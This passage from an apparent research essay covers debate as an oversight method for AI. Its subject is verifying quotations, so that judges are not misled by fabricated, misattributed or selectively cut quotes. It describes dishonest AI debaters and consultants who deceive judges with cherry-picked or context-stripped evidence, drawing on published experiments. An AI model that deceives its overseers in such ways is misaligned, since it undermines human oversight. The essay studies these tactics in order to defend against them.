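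The tool can provide most of the benefit without this drawback if it uses a loose search to find the passage and then shows the judge the source's words instead of the debater's. An honest debater is not penalized for writing "gray" for "grey", and if a debater drops the comma from "No, traitors were spared", the judge still sees it. If the debater used an ellipsis, the tool can fill in the missing words, or at least let the judge expand them. If a scanning error has garbled the stored text, the neutral party should show an image of the page, because the debater's version may be more accurate.

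Very short quotations need a separate rule. Any long engineering report probably contains the word "sound", so a search will verify the quotation regardless of what the engineers thought of the girders. Requiring a full sentence, or showing the sentence around the quoted word, prevents a debater from earning a mark for a word that could have come from any part of the report.

### How often AI assistants misquote the news

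News organizations have measured how accurately AI systems quote when nobody checks them. Rao and colleagues counted invented web addresses but left quotations missing from the cited page for a separate study. The BBC looked for such quotations in December 2024, when it gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news. Nieman Lab reports that the BBC found 13% of the quotes from its articles had been altered or did not appear in the article. According to Press Gazette, the figure comes from eight faulty quotes in 62 responses that cited BBC quotes. One response can contain several quotes, so the error rate per quote may have been lower. None of the eight came from ChatGPT.

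The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC then ran a larger test, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of questions to the free versions of the same four assistants. Of the 1,053 responses that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. The two tests don't show whether quoting had improved, because the second covered 14 languages and also counted quotes credited to the wrong speaker. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the study in July, but the assistants have changed since the test, so current rates may differ.

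Some of the faulty quotes were made up. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed statements to the Unite union and the city council that the evaluators could not find anywhere. It also changed a real quote from Unite's general secretary, from "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The meaning is close, but the words and tone are not hers. Even a loose search would reject this version as a quotation, although it might be acceptable as a paraphrase.

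Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, called the country's minerals deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT quoted her words correctly but attributed them to President Zelensky. A search for the quote would not have caught the mistake. A debater can likewise attribute a line of dialogue from a story to the wrong character, and the judge will still see the quote marked as verified. The tool should therefore treat the speaker's name as a separate claim, which a person or model has to check against the surrounding text.

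### Making misquotation impossible

A system can also prevent misquotation by restricting what the model can write when it quotes. GopherCite, a question-answering model that Menick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, supported its answers with quotes produced this way. A language model writes one token at a time, and while GopherCite was writing a quote, its software allowed only tokens that continued a passage in the source. The model could still choose a bad passage, but it could not change the wording.

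Without such control, models can make mistakes even when copying text. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small open-weight models on contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings of characters. The models mainly erred by replacing the right token with a plausible one in the middle of a passage, or by continuing to copy after the requested passage had ended.

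To find out where this happens, the researchers compared the score that a model gives the next token in the source with the score it gives the best alternative:

source margin = score of the source's next token − highest score of any other token

For most correctly copied tokens, the margin is large and positive. Errors tend to occur where the margin is near zero. When a model drifts from the source's wording, the source's token has usually scored just below another token, and when it copies past the end of the quote, the source's next token has scored just above the token that should have ended it.

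Their system, CopyGen, corrects these close calls. It first checks whether the model's latest words match a stretch of the source long enough to suggest that it is copying. If so, it proposes several more tokens to copy and has the model score each one. A small trained component raises or lowers each margin slightly, and CopyGen outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose adjusted margin is too low. Across three models and four tasks, this raised the average rate of exact copies by 35% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 40% into 54%. The gain is large, but CopyGen returns to ordinary writing whenever it rejects a proposal, so exact copies aren't guaranteed and a debate that used it would still need to search the source for each quotation.

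The debater can also cite a position in the stored document, such as "sentences 41 to 42", and the neutral party's software then retrieves the text and shows it to the judge. This recreates the conditions of the MNIST debates, in which a debater chose a pixel's location and its true value came from the image. Anthropic's Citations API already returns references tied to exact characters in the source document (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, *Cited but Not Verified*, 2026), and LongCite (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) trains models to cite supporting sentences by number.

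In a debate, citing sentences by number has an advantage over restricting the model's choice of tokens. Anyone can submit a sentence number, including a human debater, whereas restriction works only if the debate's organizer controls the software that runs the debaters. The numbers must refer to one fixed copy of the source, since inserting a sentence would shift every number after it. Numbering sentences is also safer than numbering characters, because a debater cannot quote "able" from "unable". A debater can still cite the wrong sentence by mistake. The judge then sees genuine text that doesn't fit the argument, and the debater can correct the citation in the next turn if there is one.

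### When a genuine quotation supports only part of a claim

Debaters usually offer a quotation to support a claim, and the claim often goes further than the quotation. Suppose A writes that the engineers found no cracks and cleared the bridge for 40-ton trucks, then quotes the verified sentence "We found no cracks in the main girders." The sentence supports only the first half of the claim, but a judge who sees it marked as verified may accept both halves.

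Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. After confirming that a quote was genuine, they gave a judging model the question, the claim and its quotes, but no other text, and asked whether the quotes supported every point of the claim. For claims that failed, they then searched the guideline sections that the answering model had read for better quotes. The results for six of the fourteen models show how far apart genuine quotation and full support can be:

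| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported after the search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotes fully supported only a little over a third of its claims and partly supported nearly all the rest. For most of the partly supported claims, the guidelines contained full support, but the model quoted too little of the text. Longer claims explained only part of the shortfall.

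Tight limits on quotation may make this worse in a debate. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 quoted characters per turn, which is about two sentences. A claim with three parts may need more. A debater can avoid the problem by making smaller claims, each with its own quotation. Otherwise the opponent has to use some of its own limited space to point out which part lacks support.

### Asking a model to judge a paraphrase

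When the debater doesn't quote at all, the checker has to compare the claim with the source. Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested this in *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 models, and the agents searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program then split each report into sentences and matched each sentence to its citation, using fixed rules rather than a language model.

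The researchers ran three checks on every pair of sentence and source. Software tested whether the link returned a page. A judging model then decided whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and, in a separate step, whether it supported the specific facts. A sentence failed this last check if the page contradicted it or did not mention the facts, or if the judging model was uncertain.

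| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A judge who opened one of GPT-5.4's links would almost always find a real page on the right subject, but about half the time the page would not support the sentence that cited it. Finding a real, relevant page is therefore poor evidence that the source supports the claim. GPT-5.4 did much better on the clinical guidelines, where its quotes fully supported 75.6% of its claims. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, but it is easier to cite accurately from a few known documents than from the open web, which is another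 reason to give debaters a closed set of documents.

The models cited sources less accurately when they searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. With two uses, the sources supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's sentences and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With ten, the figures were 45.9% and 74.4%, and with 150 they were 16.7% and 57.9%. The sources stayed on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. If so, a debater that has read more of the evidence may also misattribute more of it.

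Part of the measured failure may come from the matching rule. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If an agent meant the citation to cover only the last sentence, the earlier ones would fail even if the source supported the last one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied each citation only to the nearest claim, which avoids this error but leaves more claims without a citation. A debate needs neither rule if debaters must state exactly which claim each citation supports.

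### How far to trust the checker

These percentages also depend on how often the judging model is right. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they do not report an error rate. They cite *AttributionBench*, a 2024 test of whether models can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80%, on a measure that gives both kinds of claim equal weight. That model is now very old, but the newer judging models in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* flagged much of the text in error-free answers even when given the source, so checkers can raise far too many false alarms.

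A simple calculation shows how much such errors matter. Suppose a checker is wrong one time in five, both when a claim has support and when it does not. If the true share of supported claims is s, the share that the checker passes is

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 76.8% would then correspond to a true rate of about 95%, and GPT-5.4's 47.7% to about 46%. GPT-5.4's score would hardly change, but most of Claude Opus 4.5's apparent failures would be the checker's mistakes. The one-in-five figure is only an assumption, but it shows that an imperfect checker penalizes careful debaters most, because most of their claims are sound and any sound claim can be wrongly rejected.

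Some of a checker's apparent errors are disagreements about what support means. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Seo and colleagues, which compared fact-checking models on 14 tests and found that ambiguous cases changed the models' ranking considerably. If the report says that the girders showed "no significant corrosion", readers will disagree about whether it supports the claim that they were free of rust, and a checker that can only answer yes or no will match only some of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used four verdicts: full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. In a debate, the checker should also identify the part of the claim that lacks support, so that the debaters can argue about the corrosion rather than about whether the checker was right.

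Human scholars also cite sources that do not support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of how accurately medical articles represent the works they cite. Most of these citations are paraphrases, although the field calls them quotations. About 17% were wrong, and about half of those errors were serious. The rate had not clearly improved in recent years. By the figures in *Cited but Not Verified*, the best model misrepresented its sources 23% of the time, though the difference from the human rate could easily come from the checker. The other leading models did so 31% to 61% of the time. A judge therefore cannot assume that an unsupported citation is a lie, since honest experts regularly make the same mistake.

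### When to require exact words

Exact words are worth requiring when a small change in wording would change the answer. This covers numbers, dates, definitions, conditions such as "unless" and "only if", and any dispute about what someone said or promised. In these cases a support check adds a risk of error for no benefit, because the debater can quote the sentence. If the source is in another language, the debater should quote the original and offer the translation as a paraphrase, which the opponent can challenge.

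A rule that allowed only quotations would exclude a lot of good evidence. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the wrong verdicts in their debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. In 14%, it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. A debater may need to summarize a table, describe how a character changes over fifty pages, or point out that the inspection report never mentions the bearings. No single sentence shows any of these things. A person or model that has read the whole document can check them, though it is easier to miss something in a longer document.

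The debaters can determine how often a support check is needed. A may paraphrase freely if it says where in the source the support is. The debate moves on unless B objects, in which case A must cite the exact sentences. The dispute often ends there because the judge can compare them with the paraphrase herself. The support check is needed only when A says that no short passage would be enough. It should then cover the full stored document, not just the lines A selected, and run on a different model from the debaters', since models that act as judges tend to favor their own output.

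## Accurate quotations that mislead by leaving out context

Suppose an inquiry into a shipwreck concludes, "It is not true that the captain lied." A debater quotes only the words "the captain lied". The tool finds them in the report and marks the quotation as verified. The tool has worked correctly, but a sentence can contain a shorter sentence without asserting it. The same words would also match if the report said "The mate claims that the captain lied" or "Nobody aboard believes that the captain lied".

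Stricter matching cannot catch an accurate quotation that misleads, and replacing the debater's quotation with the source's words changes nothing, because the two are identical. The judge needs to see text from outside the quotation, and how far away that text is depends on how the debater has misled her.

### Four ways to mislead with exact words

These examples all come from the same invented inquiry.

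| What the debater does | What the judge sees | What she is missing | Where the missing text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts a sentence | "the captain lied" | "It is not true that" | In the same sentence |
| Drops a later reversal | "The log gives a false position." | "We later found that we had misread the log." | In the next sentence or a hundred pages on |
| Hides who is speaking | "He never sounded the alarm." | The speaker is the mate, who is also under suspicion | Usually where the testimony begins |
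| Chooses unrepresentative passages | Three log entries with a wrong position | Three hundred entries with the right one | Throughout the document |

The transcripts that Michael and colleagues published include cases of all four. One story is about changelings, people whose bodies doctors have altered for life on other planets. A consultant argued, wrongly, that the main benefit of becoming a changeling was superhuman power, and quoted a line about the "advantages of changeling bodies". The judge asked for the text that followed. The consultant supplied the start of the next sentence and then the sentence after it, but left out the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" in between. The judge could see the gap because each certified quote came with numbers giving its position in the story. When the consultant finally supplied the missing words, the judge's confidence in the right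 answer rose from 60% to 90%.

Another debate was about whether a telepath named Perat had manipulated a woman named Evelyn or had trusted her because she fooled him. The debater arguing for manipulation quoted a line in which Perat watches her dance and never takes "his probe from her mind". The quotation ended just before the words "it was not too difficult to elude the probe", which the opponent supplied in the next turn.

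A quotation can mislead when the debater leaves out who said it. In a debate about a story with scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter, a debater quoted the words "not ferocious, neither" as something the hero learns when he goes there. The judge noticed that the words came long before the hero met any of the creatures, and guessed that another character had said them. But knowing the speaker can also give a debater an excuse to dismiss good evidence. In a different debate, the decisive quotation was a character's account of who owns an asteroid under common law. The opponent replied that the character was lying, but offered no evidence and lost.

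The hardest case to detect involved a Russian spy who sells weapons to two Cubans. The question was whether he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans or take the blame for his plans. He tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." He also takes an invoice from them and, much later, plants it in a stolen car, and the Cubans are arrested. When two people debated the question, one quoted the planted invoice, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer, that the spy wanted scapegoats.

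In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about a disturbance. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned the arrest but not the planted invoice. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which have nothing to do with the Cubans. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer but said that some evidence might be hidden.

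Michael and colleagues picked several of these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts illustrate the methods but don't show how common each one is. The pattern also appears outside debates about documents. In the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer.

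### What a single expert can hide

A debater limited to verified quotes can hide evidence but cannot forge it, a situation economists have modeled. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product. The salesman can report each fact precisely, vaguely or not at all, but cannot say anything false.

If a buyer can tell when a salesman is withholding something, the salesman will reveal everything that matters. Suppose a product has a test score between 0 and 10, with every score equally likely. If the buyer treated silence as a sign of an average score, 5, every salesman with a higher score would reveal it. Silence would then mean a score of 5 or less, which averages 2.5, so every salesman with a score above 2.5 would reveal it too. This repeats until only a salesman with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by revealing it. The buyer should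 therefore assume the worst about anything withheld, and a salesman who expects this does best by disclosing.

A judge who hasn't read the document cannot use this rule, because she doesn't know which passages exist. Milgrom points out that in his result the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behavior) once the listener is unsure what the speaker knows. *Strategic Argumentation* adds doubt about the motive of an adviser who cannot lie but may be either honest or pursuing his own agenda.

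Khan and colleagues found that when a consultant produced no contrary evidence, judges in consultancy had great difficulty telling whether none existed or the consultant was concealing it. A judge who always assumed concealment would reject honest consultants who had no such evidence to present.

### What two opponents bring out

A second debater changes this, because someone who has read the document now gains by revealing what the first debater hid. The argument has four steps:

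1. Both debaters know the whole document, and exactly one of their answers is right.
2. Suppose the passages shown so far would lead the judge to the wrong answer.
3. The debater with the right answer would lose. Since the document as a whole supports that answer, there is some further passage, or set of passages, that would change her mind.
4. The debater shows it. The opponent may reply with something else, but the debate cannot settle on the wrong answer while the honest side still has evidence that would overturn it.

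The judge no longer has to guess what either side is hiding. She can take the evidence at face value and wait to see whether anyone adds to it. She should see whatever would change her verdict, even though she won't see the whole document.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition of this kind is enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of its points, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. In a debate, a debater with the right answer always wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, but that competition is not generally sufficient for an unsophisticated or poorly informed one. Strongly opposed interests between the parties can make up for some of that decision-maker's disadvantage, and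 the interests of two debaters with contradictory answers are completely opposed.

That opposition doesn't help when both answers are wrong, because neither debater gains by revealing the truth. In one of the debates that Michael and colleagues published, the question asked for the specialties of two doctors, and the choices were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The debater assigned "Blood, Brain" admitted that both were wrong and quoted the real specialties, medicine and surgery. The judge treated the admission as a reason to favor the other side.

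The third step also requires a passage that proves the point. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that much weaker evidence can be enough. In their model, several parties know the truth, have conflicting interests and speak in turn. Nobody needs to be able to prove the whole truth, as long as someone can refute each false claim. The listener can then believe a claim unless another party refutes it.

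This suits quotations well, because one sentence can often disprove a claim even when no single sentence could establish the right answer. The rule still fails for claims that no quotation can refute. If A says the engineers checked the bearings and the report never mentions bearings, B has nothing to quote, so the judge should ask A to quote the passage that says so.

### If nobody could verify the quotations

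Without a trusted check, debaters could invent passages as easily as quote real ones. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes an expert who faces no direct penalty for lying and cannot prove any claim, a setting economists call cheap talk. How much the listener can learn depends on how closely the expert's interests match hers.

In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to estimate it correctly, and the expert wants the listener's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount, b. If b is 0.1, the expert can credibly reveal only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener then guesses the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the number is exactly 0.3, the expert wants the listener to guess 0.4. Both possible guesses are 0.25 away from that, so the expert has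 no reason to misreport the range. With two ranges, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no lower range left, and the expert can't credibly tell the listener anything.

Debaters arguing for opposite answers have even less in common with the judge when they are wrong. If an unverifiable sentence would persuade her when A is right, it would also persuade her when A is wrong, so A will use it in both cases and she can learn nothing from it. The same is true of B.

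Real judges and debaters don't behave exactly like this, but Khan and colleagues found an effect in the expected direction. In their experiment with model judges, accuracy fell when the debaters had no quotation tool and could only argue. When the judges saw quotes without arguments, accuracy was higher than when they saw both. Verified quotes gave the judges facts that neither side could invent, and the arguments helped the dishonest side explain those facts away.

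### Running out of room

The argument for opposed debaters also assumes that they have space for every passage they need. Suppose a document has ten relevant passages of equal weight, seven favoring A's answer and three favoring B's. A judge who read all ten would choose A. If each debater can show at most k passages, she sees the smaller of k and 7 for A and the smaller of k and 3 for B.

| Quotes allowed per side | Passages for A | Passages for B | What the judge sees |
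|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A tie |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | A tie |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B has run out |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | The full balance |

If each side can use three quotes, the judge sees a tie, although the document favors A by more than two to one. If each can use four, B runs out of passages, and the judge can decide for A without knowing that A has three more. The limit has to exceed the number of passages on the weaker side, which the people setting the rules may not know.

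Milgrom also analyzed a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the least favorable one reported. A judge should likewise read a debater's quotes as the best the debater could find rather than a typical sample.

In practice B will fill the fourth slot with a weak passage or repeat an earlier one, so the judge has to notice that the fourth quote adds nothing. But repetition doesn't prove that a debater has run out of evidence. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater on both sides, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, models arguing for the right answer also tended to repeat themselves instead of using better evidence from the story.

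A judge who hears from only one consultant has even less to go on. A consultant defending either A or B could fill all three slots with passages supporting that answer, so the judge would see none supporting the other.

Space matters less when B can correct a misleading quotation by restoring one sentence. But the context is usually longer than the fragment cut from it. If A quotes "the captain lied" from "It is not true that the captain lied", A uses 16 characters and B needs 36 to restore the sentence. With a limit of 250 characters, A could quote fifteen such fragments, while B could restore only six such sentences. Requiring whole sentences removes most of this advantage, because A then has to include the words that B would have used to correct the quotation.

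### What went wrong in the hidden-passage experiments

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could quote 250 characters per turn, so together they could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story in each round. The judge could question both debaters after every round and decided when to stop, but lost a small part of the final score for each extra round.

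Judges scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy, across 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly strong but not conclusive. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies.

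Having an opponent mattered most when the expert was dishonest. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time, even though they quoted more text per round (402 characters) than the two debaters combined (362). The extra genuine text did not protect judges when one dishonest person chose all of it.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%). It also quoted only 127 characters of new text per round of debate. The advantage of a second debater depends on both debaters being good at finding evidence, and on the first deceiving well enough to need correcting.

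Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy between people that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes. Khan and colleagues did the same for their experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo debated and people judged. One verdict can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. A dash means the researchers did not use the label or did not report a figure for it.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debate, Michael | Consultancy, Michael | Debate, Khan | Consultancy, Khan |
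|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose or used evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
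| Right answer was hard to show with quotes | – | – | 26% | 5% |
| Right answer needed large inferences or guesses | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |

In both experiments, the most common problem in consultancy was that the judge could not get some evidence from a dishonest expert. Adding a second debater largely removed that problem but made the outcome depend on the honest debater's skill. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest debater had not used a passage in the story that clearly showed the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. The theory assumes that each debater knows every useful passage, but these debaters did not always recognize what would help them, even though they had access to the whole text.

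Lack of space was probably a smaller problem. On average, human debaters used only 362 of the 500 characters available to them in a round, although the limit did matter in some rounds. In the debate about the Russian spy, for example, the judge asked for a passage longer than the debater was allowed to quote.

The percentages are rough, because each of Michael and colleagues' columns rests on only about 25 wrong verdicts and the two teams defined their labels differently. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the passages it missed. But a stronger dishonest debater would also be better at choosing misleading passages, so the effect on the judge's accuracy is hard to predict. The right answers that were hard to show with quotes are a harder problem to fix, since even a skilled debater can't quote a sentence that isn't in the source.

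### Letting the opponent answer

The simplest remedy for selective quotation is a counter-quote from the other debater. It needs no new software, and it works even when the source reverses the quoted claim a hundred pages later. If a quotation is unrepresentative, the opponent can quote passages that support the other side. A counter-quote is the only remedy that covers all four ways of misleading the judge.

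A counter-quote takes up space that the honest debater could have used for its own case, and it requires a later turn. A misleading quotation goes unanswered if the judge stops after the opening statements or if a debater saves it for the end. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8%, the judge had ended the debate immediately after changing sides. They suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. A debate could also forbid new quotations in the final turn, or give the opponent one counter-quote that doesn't count toward its space limit whenever the last speaker introduces a passage.

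Restoring the context does not guarantee a win either. In the debate about Perat and Evelyn, the honest debater showed the judge the missing words about the probe, and the judge noted that the opponent never responded to them. But the honest debater had also falsely claimed that a different woman carried out a shooting in the story. The opponent contested this claim, and the judge agreed with the opponent and chose the wrong answer.

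### Showing the surrounding text automatically

The tool can expand every verified quote to include the whole sentence and the ones around it. This would expose "the captain lied" immediately, and it would have shown the missing words about the probe and about how few people wanted to become changelings. The protection doesn't depend on the honest debater's skill, which was the weakest point in both experiments.

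However, adding the sentence on each side of a quote gives the judge more to read. If a typical sentence has 125 characters, a 250-character quote is two sentences long, so the addition doubles its length. Two debaters could then reveal about 3.6% of an average story per round instead of 1.8%. That is still very little, but for a long technical report the extra text could run to more pages than the judge is willing to read.

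Debaters could also exploit the rule. If the added text doesn't count against the quotation limit, a debater can scatter short quotes through a chapter and have the tool reveal most of it. Counting it would make honest debaters use up part of their limit on context that usually changes nothing. A reasonable compromise is to hide the extra sentences until the judge clicks to show them, and to let the opponent mark the ones that matter.

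Showing the judge a fixed amount of text around each quotation will miss a reversal that comes far from the quoted words. The spy plants the invoice more than a thousand words after he talks about a disturbance, so a few extra sentences around the line about the disturbance would not have corrected the judge's mistake. The judge may also be unable to tell who is speaking, because a long speech can start pages before the quoted words. The tool can handle some of these cases by showing the chapter heading and the speaker's name, if the document marks them clearly.

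Position numbers require almost nothing extra, and they let the judge see where text is missing between two quotes and request exactly that text, as the judge did in the debate about changelings. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study learned to request expansions by number, including from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. But the numbers show only that text is missing, so the judge still has to decide which of many gaps to spend her time on.

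### A right to have the rest read

US courts give the opposing party a more direct remedy. Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, often called the rule of completeness, when one party introduces part of a statement, the opposing party can require it to introduce any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". This lets a lawyer correct a misleading extract right away instead of waiting for her own turn, by which time the jury may have made up its mind.

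An amendment that took effect in December 2023 strengthened the rule in two ways. The rule now covers unrecorded spoken statements as well as writings and recordings. It also lets the opposing party complete a statement over a hearsay objection, which is an objection to using a statement made outside court as proof of what it asserts. Courts had disagreed about whether such an objection could keep out the missing part after the misleading part had been admitted.

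A debate could do the same by letting B attach a passage to A's quotation. The judge would see the passage wherever the quotation appeared, and it would not count against B's allowance. Unlike a fixed window, this would let B add the planted invoice even though it is far from the quotation in the story. A also could not repeat the misleading fragment alone in later rounds.

Someone still has to decide what fairness requires, though, and in a debate that person or model must know the document. A court judge can read the whole statement before ruling, but a debate judge often cannot. Without a ruling, B could attach a page of irrelevant text to every quote A uses. One way to avoid this is to count the attached text against A's allowance if it changes the quote's meaning and against B's if it doesn't. That discourages both misleading extracts and needless additions, but after a wrong decision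 the honest debater would lose space as well as context.

Like a counter-quote, the rule depends on the opponent noticing the omission. It also applies only to what a particular quotation leaves out. If A quotes three log entries with wrong positions, and presents them completely and fairly, nothing is missing from those entries that would correct the impression. B can answer only by introducing other entries as its own evidence.

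### Rules from competitive debate

School and college debaters in the United States have long argued from quoted evidence, and their organizations have written rules against abusing it. A debater usually prepares evidence as a "card", which contains the reference and a full passage, with the words to be read aloud underlined or highlighted. Opponents can ask to see the card and read the words the speaker skipped. An AI debater could likewise submit a whole paragraph and highlight the part it relies on. The judge would read the highlighted part first, and the rest if someone challenged the quotation.

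The National Speech & Debate Association, which governs many high-school competitions, has separate rules for several abuses. Distortion means adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion. A "straw argument" is a position that an author describes only to reject it, and a debater may not present it as the author's own. Clipping means claiming to have read all of the marked text while skipping some of it. These rules cover cutting a sentence and some cases of hiding who holds a view.

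When a debater makes a formal accusation, the round stops and the judge rules on the evidence. The accused side loses if the accusation is correct, and the accuser loses if it is wrong. Debaters can avoid this risk by criticizing evidence without formally accusing the other side. The high stakes discourage cheating and frivolous complaints, but also justified complaints in doubtful cases.

Automatic defeat for a misleading quotation would be dangerous in an AI debate, because the judge may not be able to tell a lie from a mistake. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually turned against anyone caught in an obvious one. Sometimes a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied, or an honest debater had misread the story. Throwing out the quotation is a safer penalty than automatic defeat, unless there is very clear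 evidence of deliberate distortion.

### Sampling the rest of the document

Competitive debate has no general rule against choosing the one expert who agrees with you, and Rule 106 doesn't prevent a party from presenting only its best evidence. Advocates are supposed to be selective, and their opponents are supposed to present the other side. But when the truth depends on the balance of many passages, both sides may use up their quotation allowance without showing that balance.

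A neutral party could help by drawing some passages at random. In the example with seven passages for A and three for B, there are 120 ways to draw three of the ten. Of these, 35 contain three passages for A and 63 contain two for A and one for B, so the judge would see a majority for A in 98 draws, or about 82% of the time. With five random passages, the judge would see one about 92% of the time. When each debater chooses three passages, the judge always sees a tie.

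Finding the ten relevant passages is difficult because a random page from a long document will usually have nothing to do with the question. The opening and closing text that the judge requested in the consultancy about the spy was irrelevant in this way. The neutral party could search for terms that both debaters have agreed on, for example to find every log entry that gives a position, and draw at random from the results. This works well for records with a regular form, but badly for a story in which one invoice outweighs everything the spy says. A random draw will probably miss the invoice, so the judge will again need an opponent who knows where it is.

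## What judges do with the result of a check

Even when every quotation is genuine and the judge can see its context, she still has to draw the right conclusion from it. Khan and colleagues measured how often judges did so when copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued about stories that the judges could not read. Each debater could write up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and a consultant could write up to 300 per round. The 21 human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Model judges saw the same information as tags around the text.

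| | Human judges | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between those scores. In consultancy, the same judge did little better than guessing, although the consultant's quotes carried the same marks. A reliable mark therefore does little to help a model judge that hears from only one side. Human judges did much better than the model judge with consultants, but they also gained ten percentage points from a second debater.

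Picking the most persuasive draft from a larger set made the model judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. When there was an opponent, being more persuasive helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

Human judges also had a useful sense of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question raised accuracy from 88% to as much as 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so the gain may come from averaging out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. Model judges tended to be overconfident, so their stated confidence is a poorer guide to which verdicts need review.

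### How much the quotes contribute

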